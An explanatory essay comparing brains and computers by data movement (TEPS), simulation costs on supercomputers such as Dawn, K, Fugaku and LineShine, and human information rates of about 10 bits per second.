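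## Is moving data a better basis for comparison than arithmetic?

Before a computer can add two numbers, it has to bring them to an arithmetic unit, which often takes more time and energy than the addition. Adding two 32-bit numbers may use about 20 femtojoules (10^−15 joules each), while fetching them from memory can use about 1.3 million, roughly 64,000 times as much. These figures come from *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a paper on artificial networks whose units have branches like those of neurons. If brains also use more time and energy to move information than to compute with it, the rate at which they move it may measure their power better than a count of operations.

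In *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argued for comparing brains and computers by how they move data. The number of links needed to keep a computer's processors in quick contact grows faster than the number of processors, so the largest computers tend to wait for data most. The brain is also large, and it devotes much of its energy and mass to sending signals. Its communication is easier to count than its arithmetic because spikes carry nearly all of its long-distance messages, whereas nobody knows how many operations a neuron performs. AI Impacts also expected special-purpose chips to improve communication less than arithmetic, but had not investigated this.

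### Energy use in the cortex

The share of the brain's energy that goes to communication depends on what counts as communication. AI Impacts used an energy budget by Peter Lennie to estimate that the share is at least 10%. In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert analyzed the human cortex's energy use in more detail. They defined a neuron's computation as combining its inputs until it fires, and included the energy used to pump out the ions that those inputs let into the cell. They defined communication as sending spikes along axons and releasing chemicals at the synapses. They estimated that computation uses 0.1 watts and communication 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much.

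Both figures are in watts of ATP, the cells' fuel, and together they are less than a fifth of the 20 watts the whole brain takes in as glucose. Much of the rest goes to other parts of the brain, cell upkeep, and heat lost in making ATP. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites Levy and Calvert for the claim that about 95% of neural energy goes to communication. That is roughly right only if the total includes only communication and computation.

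By contrast, *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* reports that synaptic transmission uses the most energy, mostly to pump ions back out of the receiving cell. Levy and Calvert would count this pumping as computation. *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* likewise reports that estimates for the mammalian cortex commonly attribute more energy use to synaptic transmission than to spikes.

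The brain's anatomy gives firmer evidence that communication matters. White matter, the bundles of insulated axons that link distant regions, makes up about half of the human brain, according to *Making BREAD*, a review of what AI could borrow from biology. White matter uses less energy than grey matter, but it probably would not have evolved to take up so much space if it contributed little. However, AI Impacts conceded that a computer with a different design could do the brain's work and be limited by something other than communication.

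### The brain's TEPS

Graph500, the benchmark that measures how fast a machine follows links in a large network, gave AI Impacts its unit, traversed edges per second (TEPS). A brain can't run the benchmark, but it is already a network, with neurons as the points and synapses as the links. AI Impacts therefore counted each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge:

(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

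Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, held the record at the time with 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) put the brain at between one and thirty times the power of the best supercomputer.

AI Impacts regarded the TEPS comparison as a relatively independent complement to the estimates of Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom. The machine test is new, but the brain's figure comes from multiplying synapses by firing rates, as Hall and Kurzweil also did, and is close to Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses per second. The real advantage of TEPS is that it doesn't require deciding how many operations each arriving spike is worth, a step that accounted for a factor of 320 between the estimates of Freitas and Bostrom.

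### Is a spike like a traversed edge?

A spike could carry more information than a traversed edge, because its exact timing may matter. AI Impacts thought this would make little difference, since doubling the number of possible firing times adds only one bit to the message. One author expected the error to be less than a factor of two.

The benchmark's search method is a bigger problem. In the main Graph500 test the links have no weights, and the score includes links that a fast program skips. Once such a program has reached most of the points, it checks the neighbours of each remaining point only until it finds one it has already reached. A simulation of spiking neurons can't take this shortcut, because every arriving spike changes the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse. A machine with the brain's TEPS score may therefore be able to deliver far fewer spikes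 than a brain does.

The estimate also ignores signals inside neurons. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes that artificial networks could save energy by doing more processing in their units' branches and sending fewer messages between units. If real neurons do the same, counting the messages between them misses the internal processing that reduces the need for messages. AI Impacts accordingly described its figure as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate the brain's connections and firing.

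Points in the benchmark's network also have fewer links than neurons do, an average of 32 compared with 3,600 to 6,400, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses. AI Impacts argued that the total number of links matters more than the number per point. If ten connected points have ten links each, they can be treated as a single point with about 90 links to the rest of the network, and the search is about equally hard.

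By this standard, the benchmark's networks are not far from the brain in size. The network Fugaku searched had about 8.8 trillion points and 140 trillion links, nearly four-fifths of AI Impacts' lower estimate of the number of synapses in the brain. AI Impacts guessed that in practice the work needed for a search grows with the number of links times its logarithm. If so, following one link in a network the size of the brain would take only a few per cent more work than in Fugaku's.

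Moving data between simulated neurons should be easier than moving it between the points in Graph500, which are connected at random. Neurons connect mostly to others nearby, so a programmer could keep many connected neurons on the same chip.

### The current record and the price forecast

NVIDIA's cluster set a Graph500 record of 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS in November 2025. That is 23 times AI Impacts' low estimate for the brain and nearly two-thirds of its high estimate. If AI Impacts' assumptions hold, a cluster that companies can rent may already be able to carry as many signals per second as a human brain.

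But the record has been within the range from the start. Sequoia's score was already slightly above the low estimate, and eleven years of progress have not taken the record past the high estimate, which is 36 times the low one. A score within this range is therefore weak evidence that a machine matches a brain. If the high estimate is right, Sequoia fell short of the brain by a factor of nearly 30, and the new record still falls short by a factor of 1.6.

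AI Impacts also forecast when this level of performance would become cheap. In 2015 a billion TEPS cost about $0.26 per hour, which put the price of a brain's worth at $4,700 to $170,000 per hour. Grace's group guessed that TEPS would become ten times cheaper every four years. To reach $100 per hour, about the wage of a well-paid person, the price had to fall by a factor of 47 to 1,700:

4 × log₁₀(47) ≈ 7 years

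4 × log₁₀(1,700) ≈ 13 years

Its summary gives the range as seven to fourteen years, or 2022 to 2029.

Each of the 8,192 H100 chips in the record run contributed about 50 billion TEPS, so matching the brain's range would take 360 to 12,800 chips. For the total to be $100 per hour, each chip would have to cost 28 cents per hour at the low end of that range and less than one cent at the high end. NVIDIA claims three times better performance per dollar than a comparable system in the top ten, but gives no hourly price. Cloud companies commonly charged $2 to $3 per hour for an H100 in 2025. At $2, the chips would cost $720 to $26,000 per hour.

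The price per TEPS had fallen by a factor of about 6 in ten years, whereas AI Impacts' guess implied a factor of more than 300. The two prices are not strictly comparable, because AI Impacts spread the cost of a supercomputer over three years, while a rental price includes the owner's profit, but this difference can hardly explain a fiftyfold shortfall. By this measure, prices have not fallen fast enough to meet the early end of the forecast, and they would have to fall by another factor of about 250 by 2029 to meet the late end.

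But the forecast has already come true on small networks. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, lists a single computer in Changsha that reached 1.8 trillion TEPS while using 83 watts. Ten of these computers would match the low estimate for the brain and would almost certainly cost less than $100 per hour to run. However, the network it searched had only 67 million points and about a billion links, so ten such networks would have less than a ten-thousandth as many links as the brain has synapses. A TEPS score is therefore of little use for comparison with the brain without the size of the network.

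### Converting TEPS to FLOP/s

In its overview of brain estimates, AI Impacts converted the TEPS range into FLOP/s so that readers could compare it with other figures. In a small sample of computers, it found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. Assuming that the brain has the same ratio, it arrived at about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. (Dividing by exactly 1.7 gives slightly more.)

The table repeats the calculation with newer machines. The TEPS scores for Fugaku, Eos, Aurora and Frontier come from Graph500's June 2025 list, and their HPL speeds come from TOP500 and Tom's Hardware. The record cluster has no known HPL score, so its row uses an estimate based on the HPL speed per chip of Eos, an older NVIDIA machine that also uses H100 chips.

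| Machine | Billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s | FLOPs per traversed edge | Resulting brain estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' sample | 1.7 | 590 | 1.1 × 10^16 to 3.8 × 10^17 |
| Record cluster, November 2025 | about 1.4 | 730 | 1.3 × 10^16 to 4.7 × 10^17 |
| Fugaku | 0.46 | 2,200 | 3.9 × 10^16 to 1.4 × 10^18 |
| Eos | 0.32 | 3,100 | 5.6 × 10^16 to 2.0 × 10^18 |
| Aurora | 0.069 | 14,600 | 2.6 × 10^17 to 9.3 × 10^18 |
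| Frontier | 0.022 | 45,600 | 8.2 × 10^17 to 2.9 × 10^19 |

Using Frontier's ratio instead of AI Impacts' makes the brain estimate almost 80 times higher, although the figures for synapses and spikes are the same. Frontier has a lot of arithmetic hardware relative to how fast it follows links, and the conversion assumes the same of the brain. The conversion therefore counts each spike arriving at a synapse as 45,600 FLOPs, whereas Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 for processing the same event.

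Software also affects the brain estimate. Eos and the record cluster use the same kind of chip, but the cluster reached about four times as many TEPS per chip, which lowers the estimate by a factor of about four. NVIDIA credits a new program that lets the chips message one another directly instead of through the machine's general-purpose processors. Using Fugaku's mostly low-precision HPL-MxP speed instead of its HPL speed raises the estimate by a factor of 4.5.

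Computers don't share one balance between arithmetic and communication, since Fugaku's ratio is 21 times Frontier's. This weakens the case for the conversion, which would be reasonable if similar trade-offs had led brains and computers to a similar balance. The estimate is more informative in TEPS, where it doesn't depend on how much arithmetic hardware a particular customer wanted.

### Simulating synapses on a conventional chip

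A simple example shows why a chip's arithmetic speed can be a poor guide to how fast it would simulate a brain. Suppose that a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and can read 4 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory. To process a spike at a synapse, it reads a 4-byte weight and does two operations, a multiplication and an addition:

4 × 10^12 bytes per second ÷ 4 bytes = 10^12 weights per second

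10^12 weights per second × 2 operations = 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s

The chip runs at 0.2% of its peak speed, as the roofline formula would predict. Newer chips with smaller weights do no better. Sharma gives NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform a memory bandwidth of 22 × 10^12 bytes per second and a peak of about 50 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip at 4 bits, a figure that assumes the chip can skip many zeros. At 4 bits, each weight takes up half a byte, so the chip can read 44 × 10^12 weights per second and do 88 × 10^12 operations with them, again about 0.2% of its peak.

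A chip can avoid this limit by reusing weights. If the chip in the example applies each weight to 500 inputs before reading the next one, it does 1,000 operations for every 4 bytes and can reach its peak. Companies that run language models reuse weights by processing many users' requests together, which is possible because the model's weights are the same for everyone. Training also reuses weights, because many examples pass through the network before the program changes the weights.

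A simulated brain has fewer chances to reuse a weight, because each synapse has its own and a spike uses it once. Even 500 copies of the same brain, simulated with different experiences, would rarely need the same weight in the same millisecond, and their weights would differ once they began to learn.

A chip running at 0.2% of its peak can still be fast enough, because spikes are rare. Reading 4 bytes for every spike in AI Impacts' range requires between 7 × 10^13 and 2.6 × 10^15 bytes per second, which 18 to 640 of the chips in the example could supply. Storing the weights would take 7,200 to 12,800 chips if each had 100 billion bytes of memory, so in this idealized case memory size is a tighter limit than memory speed. A real program would also lose time collecting scattered data and sending spikes between thousands of chips.

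### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips copy some of the brain's organization to reduce this traffic. A synapse stores its weight where it acts on the signal, so the brain doesn't need to fetch the weight from a separate memory. A typical digital neuromorphic chip similarly has many small processing units, each with its own memory for the neurons and synapses it simulates. The units exchange short messages when simulated neurons fire and do little work the rest of the time.

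Intel's Hala Point, a research system from 2024, shows how much this can change. Its 1,152 chips have a combined memory bandwidth of 16 × 10^15 bytes per second, the same as 4,000 of the chips in the example. The whole system uses at most 2,600 watts. Intel says it can process more than 380 trillion synapses per second. That rate is well inside AI Impacts' range for the human brain.

But Hala Point can store only 128 billion synapses. Storing as many as AI Impacts estimates the brain has would take 1,400 to 2,500 of these systems, which would together use about 4 to 7 megawatts at full power. Providing enough memory is hard because memory built into a processor takes up much more chip area per bit than separate memory chips. Hala Point also reaches its full speed only by using each synapse about 3,000 times per second, while the brain uses each of its synapses 0.1 to 2 times per second.

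Spikes still have to travel between the units, and the connections between chips are much slower than those within them. Hala Point can move 3.5 × 10^15 bytes per second between the units on its chips, but only 5 × 10^12 between chips, 700 times less. In 2013, *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* warned that designers must judge such a system by the power it needs for memory access and sending spikes as well as for computation. A larger system needs more chips, so more of its spikes have to cross these slow links unless its designers keep most connections local.

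## What have brain simulations on supercomputers shown?

Nobody can run a brain on a computer, but several groups have simulated networks of neurons on supercomputers with known HPL scores. These simulations are the closest anyone has come to giving a benchmarked machine brain-like work. Researchers can use them to compare the arithmetic a machine could have done with the arithmetic the simulation needed, and to examine what the simulated network did.

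### IBM's cat-scale cortex

In November 2009 a team at IBM, led by Dharmendra Modha, announced a simulation of 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses, which it said exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. The simulation ran on Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors, 144 trillion bytes of memory and an HPL score of 0.416 petaflop/s. The team used point neurons, which have a single voltage and no branches. The synapses could change strength as the network ran. The simulation advanced in steps of a tenth of a millisecond.

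Modha (2009) reported that the network ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. The slowdown depended on how often the neurons fired. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on a later simulator, puts the slowdown at about 643 times for an average of one spike per second. Modha also gave a figure of 83 times. If the slowdown is proportional to the firing rate, that would mean each neuron fired about once every eight seconds on average.

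Memory decided how large a network the team could simulate. Between 2006 and 2009 its networks grew from 8 million neurons to 1.62 billion, but in all four of its main runs the computer had between 16 and 19 bytes of memory per synapse. Modha predicted that a human-scale cortex might run in nearly real time in 2019, on a machine with 4 petabytes of memory and a speed of 1 exaflop/s. The speed follows from the 2009 run, which simulated about 4.5% of a human cortex on a machine that he rated at 0.5 petaflop/s:

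0.5 petaflop/s ÷ 0.045 × 83 ≈ 920 petaflop/s

The 0.5 petaflop/s is Dawn's peak speed, and the slowdown factor of 83 applies only if the neurons hardly ever fire. If they fire once per second, the same calculation gives about 7 exaflop/s.

When the team stimulated the network, activity spread through it in patterns much like those neuroscientists record from real cortex. The network also alternated between active and quiet periods, as the brain does in sleep, but it did not produce any behaviour. Modha wrote that the rat-scale simulation did not sniff cheese and the cat-scale one did not chase the rat.

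A few days later Henry Markram, whose Blue Brain Project also used an IBM supercomputer, wrote to the company's chief technology officer, copying reporters, and called the announcement a scam. According to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009), he objected that the point neurons left out 99.999% of the brain, including the neurons' branches and the details of their ion channels. His own models divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments, each with its own voltage.

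Modha had not claimed to have built a cat's brain. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he corrected every journalist who interviewed him: "No, no, it's not a cat brain. A cat-SCALE simulation." His team won the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards achievements in high-performance computing. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at a university working with IBM's competitors, was impressed that the team had spread the work over so many processors with only a 0.3% difference in load.

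Both men therefore accepted that the run had matched a cat's cortex only in its number of neurons and synapses. Markram thought this did not justify mentioning a cat at all. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung argued in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American, that the same criticism could also apply to Markram's own project, Blue Brain. Anyone can solve a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain, Seung wrote, and Blue Brain had no well-defined test of success either. Its neurons were more realistic than IBM's, but nobody had mapped the wiring of the cortex, so Markram assumed that neurons connect at random wherever their branches touch.

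In 2009 Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years. Blue Brain's main publication, in 2015, described a simulation of 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, about 1/50,000 of the number in IBM's network. Seung's complaint also still applies, since the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists the lack of standard evaluation criteria as one of the field's main problems.

### Two million operations per synapse

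In 2013 a Japanese and German team simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on the K computer in Kobe. According to RIKEN (2013), the Japanese research institute that ran the machine, the simulation used 82,944 processors and took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. *Digital Twin Brain* gives 1.86 billion neurons, 11.1 trillion synapses and 2,482 seconds, which is nearly the same computing time per synapse. The team again used point neurons and connected them at random. According to *K computer is unleashed for largest neuronal network simulation ever* (2014), the aim was to test the technology, so the researchers did not expect to learn anything new about the brain.

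K's HPL score was 10.5 petaflop/s. At that speed, the arithmetic it could have done in 40 minutes comes to

1.05 × 10^16 FLOP/s × 2,400 seconds = 2.5 × 10^19 FLOPs

2.5 × 10^19 ÷ (10.4 × 10^12 synapses) ≈ 2.4 million FLOPs per synapse

The simulated network needed far less. If its neurons fired seven times per second, about the rate in an earlier run with the same software, NEST, each synapse received seven spikes in the simulated second. That takes seven FLOPs at one addition per spike, or 700 at 100 FLOPs per spike, Carlsmith's highest allowance.

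Small time steps add little arithmetic to this. NEST simulations often advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, as in *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics*, a study of monkey visual cortex. If the simulation on K did too, each neuron needed 10,000 updates per simulated second. At about 10 FLOPs per update and 6,000 synapses per neuron, these updates took about 17 FLOPs per synapse per simulated second. The useful arithmetic was therefore at most about 0.03% of what the machine could have done.

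Most of the time probably went on sorting spikes. According to *CerebroSim*, which reviews earlier methods, the K software sent every spike to every process, the part of the program running on one processor. Each process then had to check whether any of its own neurons should receive the spike. A neuron with 6,000 synapses can have targets on at most 6,000 of the 82,944 processors, so at least 93% of these checks found nothing. At seven spikes per second, the network produced about 12 billion spikes, and each processor had to check all of them in 2,400 seconds:

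2,400 seconds ÷ (1.2 × 10^10 spikes) = 200 nanoseconds per spike

A processor takes roughly 100 nanoseconds to fetch one item from its main memory, so 200 nanoseconds is a plausible time for looking up a spike in a large table. In that time, one of K's processors could have done about 25,000 FLOPs, but its arithmetic units had no data to process.

This is only a rough reconstruction, but later work on NEST supports it. In 2018 Jakob Jordan and colleagues published a version that sent spikes only to the processes that needed them. On another supercomputer, it cut the time needed to simulate one second of a network of 520 million neurons from 28.5 minutes to 5.2. The simulated network was the same, so most of the original running time was due to the software.

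The team needed 82,944 processors to have enough memory for the simulation. Each synapse took up 24 bytes, according to Gizmodo, and the whole simulation used about a petabyte. Because the data was spread over so many processors, nearly every spike had to travel to thousands of other processors.

Asian Scientist's *Largest Neuronal Network Simulated By Japanese Supercomputer* (2013) put the network at 1% of the size of the brain's. Scaling up from this result is not a reliable way to estimate the brain's computation, because nearly all of the resulting figure is arithmetic that the K computer never did. Multiplying by 100 for size and by 2,400 for real-time speed suggests that a full network would need 240,000 K computers, or 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which matches some of the highest estimates for the brain.

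### Networks with as many neurons as a human brain

In 2012, Modha's group passed the human brain's neuron count by simulating 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on Sequoia, which had an HPL score of 16.3 petaflop/s. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time. The network had six times as many neurons as a brain but no more synapses, because each neuron had only about 260. The group was testing a design for a neuromorphic chip and said it had not built a realistic simulation of the human brain.

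In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues published a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, running on 14,012 graphics processors. They based its wiring on brain scans and adjusted the model until it reproduced the slow changes in blood oxygen that scanners record in a resting person. They also gave it a simple visual task. Matching the scanner recordings was a more demanding goal than filling a machine's memory, but a model with many adjustable values can match such coarse signals even if its mechanism is wrong.

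*CerebroSim* describes the largest run on an exascale machine. In 2026 researchers in China used 18,432 of LineShine's nodes to simulate 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They assigned neurons to small blocks of the brain in proportion to the grey matter seen in scans, and used other scans to set how strongly the blocks connect. They drew the strengths of individual synapses at random.

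The program sustained 24.4 petaflop/s. In proportion to the nodes used, that is 1.4% of LineShine's HPL score and about 1.4 times its HPCG score. A prediction of the simulation's speed based on HPL would therefore have been more than 70 times too high, whereas one based on HPCG would have been close. The program was limited by the same factors that limit HPCG, and by slow communication. The average message carrying spikes was 357 bytes long, but LineShine's network needs packets of several thousand bytes to approach its full speed. The researchers therefore combined messages going the same way and sent them early when the simulated axons had long delays. This made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times faster than it was with standard communication methods.

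LineShine has about twice the speed and three times the memory that Modha asked for. But *CerebroSim* reports only how long the core simulation ran, up to about 50 minutes, and not how much brain activity it simulated in that time, so the run cannot confirm his prediction of near real-time speed.

To save memory, the team also developed a way to avoid storing synapses. Whenever a neuron fires, the program recreates its connections from a formula that always produces the same random numbers. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. The method works only if the synapses never change, so the network cannot learn. The team left learning out of the model anyway, because it thought there was too little biological evidence to set learning rules for a whole brain.

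The published results give the firing times of 5,638 neurons from one area of the cortex, in a normal version of the model and in a version with epilepsy. Firing was steadier in the normal version, but the model had no body or task through which this difference could have affected behaviour. *CerebroSim* also notes an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and real brain scans.

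### A more detailed mouse cortex

In 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle used Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with between 9 and 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) says the model covers 86 connected regions and draws on the Allen Institute's measurements of real cells and their connections. Like Markram, the team divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments. Anton Arkhipov, one of the team's leaders, told GeekWire (2025) that one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to simulate, and that models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

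The first of IBM's four runs had also simulated about 8 million neurons, with twice as many synapses as the Fugaku model. It used 4,096 processors and ran 10 times slower than real time. Fugaku has more than 40,000 times the peak speed of those processors combined, but its simulation still ran three times slower than IBM's. Most of the additional computing power went into simulating detail within the neurons.

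*CerebroSim* reports an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s for the Fugaku simulation, less than 2% of the machine's HPL score. Over 32 seconds, that is about 26 million FLOPs per neuron for each simulated millisecond. Carlsmith's example of a detailed neuron model needed roughly 10 billion, about 400 times as many, so even detailed neuron models can differ widely in how much computation they require.

The table compares the machines. Its last column gives the HPL score multiplied by the slowdown and divided by the number of synapses, as in the calculation for K.

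| Machine | HPL (petaflop/s) | Neurons | Synapses | Model of a neuron | Times slower than real time | FLOPs available per synapse per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn, 2009 | 0.416 | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | Point | 83 (few spikes) | 4,000 |
| Sequoia, 2012 | 16.3 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Point, for a chip design | 1,542 | 180,000 |
| K, 2013 | 10.5 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point | 2,400 | 2.4 million |
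| Fugaku, 2025 | 442 | 9 to 10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 32 | 540 million |
| LineShine, 2026 | 2,198 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Not reported | Unknown |

If these simulations' computing requirements measured the brain's processing power, a brain with 100 trillion synapses would need 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s based on the Dawn run and 5 × 10^22 based on the Fugaku run, more than 100,000 times as much. The difference reflects how detailed the simulated neurons were, how often they fired, and how well the software suited the machine. Both figures probably overstate the computing needed to do what a brain does, because the machines spent much of their time moving data, and a program that only had to do the brain's tasks would not have to track every cell.

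The simulations do not set a lower limit either. A simulation that needed little computing power would show that a certain speed is enough only if the simulated network did something that requires a brain, and none of the networks in the table did. The most detailed, the mouse cortex, does not learn, lacks the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions, and receives only crude sensory input. Arkhipov expects a macaque's brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku. If each neuron took as much computing time as in the mouse model, simulating one second of the macaque brain's activity would take more than five hours. Arkhipov also stressed that running a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

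### A worm with 302 neurons

Missing knowledge can hold back a simulation even when computers are fast enough. Biologists have had the wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* for 40 years but still lack a complete working model. A shortage of computing power cannot explain this, because Hodgkin–Huxley models of all 302 of the worm's neurons would need about 360 million FLOP/s, which an ordinary laptop can supply. Even at the level of detail used in the mouse cortex simulation, about 150 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes could simulate that many neurons in real time.

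The map lacks much of the information a simulation needs. Seung explained that it did not specify which synapses excite the receiving cell and which inhibit it. Most of the worm's neurons do not fire spikes, so the standard simple models do not apply, and they are harder to record from than mouse neurons. The 302 neurons belong to about 100 types, each of which may need a separate model. A human brain might be easier to model in this respect, because it has far fewer types of neuron than individual neurons.

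Researchers have since filled some of these gaps. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues published measurements of how the worm's neurons respond when a laser activates one of them. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring map, partly because of chemical signals that bypass the synapses. In 2024 a team in Beijing connected a model of 136 of the neurons to a simulated body, which moved towards food in a zigzag like a real worm's. But the team had trained the strengths of the connections to match recorded activity, and the model covers only part of what a worm can do. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that a shortage of data limits brain models in general more fundamentally than hardware does. It attributes the hardware limits on simulations of mammals to memory and the connections between processors rather than to processing speed.

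When a model fails to behave like the animal, the cause may be incorrect wiring or synapses rather than oversimplified neurons. With better data, a model with simple neurons can correctly predict some of an animal's responses. In 2009 IEEE Spectrum noted that nobody could simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly's brain with more than 125,000 point neurons, using a new wiring map and predictions of which synapses excite and which inhibit. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. The model has less than a ten-thousandth as many neurons as IBM's cat-scale network, but its predictions could be tested in a living animal.

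## Does the brain have a definite processing rate at all?

A person can take a computer's test and get a definite rate. In the passage the Foresight Institute published, Hall rates a person calculating with pencil and paper at one operation every 100 seconds, and that person's brain at 10^16 operations per second. These ratings differ by a factor of 10^18, so they can both be right only if they measure different things. Over the whole history of electronic computing, from ENIAC to LineShine, speeds have risen by a factor of about 4 × 10^14.

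### People on the machines' tests

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) measures every later machine in units of hand calculation. As a rough guide, a person has one unit of computing power if they can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. The evidence includes Nordhaus's own tests and a 1909 report by the Burroughs Adding Machine Company, in which a clerk took nine minutes to add up figures by hand and a minute and a half with a machine.

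A person's score also depends on the tool they use. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in four events out of five. Nordhaus estimates that the champion had about four and a half times the computing power of someone working by hand, while an abacus user with the lowest grade of licence had only about 10% more than someone working by hand.

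One of his measures for early machines is a formula by Moravec for the bits of information that a machine delivers per second:

(6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The first bracket estimates the number of bits in an average operation. The second is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. A person working by hand takes 7 seconds per addition and 80 per multiplication, so the average is (7 × 7 + 80) ÷ 8, or about 16 seconds. A five-digit number is about 17 bits long, and Nordhaus assumes a memory of one digit, or 3.3 bits, for hand calculation. The first bracket then comes to about 16 bits, so the person's rate is roughly 1 bit per second.

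He estimates that the VAX-11/780 is about 150 million times as powerful as hand calculation. The VAX is officially rated at 1 million instructions per second (1 MIPS), so a person calculating by hand would manage about 0.007 instructions per second, which is close to Hall's figure.

Nordhaus concluded that by 2006 computers had improved on hand calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard. His main table shows improvements by a factor of 2.05 trillion in speed, 7.1 trillion in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, and 73 trillion in computing power per hour's wage. The last figure is the highest because wages have risen about ten times as much as prices since 1850.

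By Nordhaus's measure, a computer of 2006 was about two trillion times as fast as a person. A year later, Hall rated a top-end PC at 1/100,000 of a brain. The figures differ because Nordhaus compared the computer with a person doing the kind of task computers do, while Hall compared it with the computation needed to imitate a person's neurons.

Nordhaus wrote that his index would ideally follow a changing mix of tasks, from addition to chess and flight simulation, and weight each by its cost. He lacked the data for this, so he linked addition times for the earliest machines to benchmark scores for the latest. The choice of task makes an enormous difference when comparing a computer with a person. In 2006, a PC could calculate trillions of times faster than a person. The PC program Deep Fritz was slightly better at chess than the world champion, but no program could hold an ordinary conversation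 as well as a child.

Horsepower works better as an equivalence. James Watt compared steam engines with horses by how fast each could raise a load, and one horsepower is 550 foot-pounds of work per second. An engine that replaces ten horses at a pump can replace roughly ten at a winch, because both jobs require the same physical quantity. People and computers also share many tasks, but the ratio of their performance changes by many orders of magnitude from one task to the next, so no single test can supply a human equivalent for all of them.

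### Ten bits per second

Psychologists began measuring human performance in bits per second soon after Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, and a choice among 1,000 carries about ten. William Hick found in 1952 that reaction time rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of options, according to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*. This suggests that people process choices at a constant number of bits per second.

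Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed such measurements and put the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. They count the different actions a person could take in a given time and ignore variations that make no difference to the task. An advanced typist copies 120 words per minute, or two per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

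2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

The force of each keystroke does not count, because it does not change the text. The Transmitter reported in an interview about the work that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

Slow fingers do not explain the result, because the rate is also low when people only have to take in information. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record-holder needed about 5.5 seconds to take in one of roughly 2^65 possible arrangements, a rate of nearly 12 bits per second. Memory champions have memorized a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits per second and rows of binary digits at about 5.

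Some activities score higher. Zheng and Meister list 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and up to 50 for recognizing objects. They also list 39 for speech in 17 languages, three times the 13 they calculate for listening to English at a lecturer's pace. Much of that difference probably comes from how each calculation estimates the predictability of language. They are not troubled by a factor of three or even ten, because the gap they want to explain is far larger. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has 6 million of them:

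270 × 6,000,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second

This is about 10^8 times the rate of behaviour. The optic nerve carries less, at most about 10^8 bits per second, because the retina compresses the image. A spike carries about two bits, so a single cortical neuron firing a few times per second can transmit about as much information as a person's behaviour does. If all 86 billion neurons fired at the average rate Carlsmith uses, 0.1 to 1 spike per second, together they would send 2 × 10^10 to 2 × 10^11 bits per second. The brain's rate therefore depends on where it is measured, even when every measurement is in bits per second.

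Other neuroscientists have accepted the result for deliberate tasks. Anthony Zador, who is thanked in the paper's acknowledgments, described the limit in Scientific American as "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation". According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

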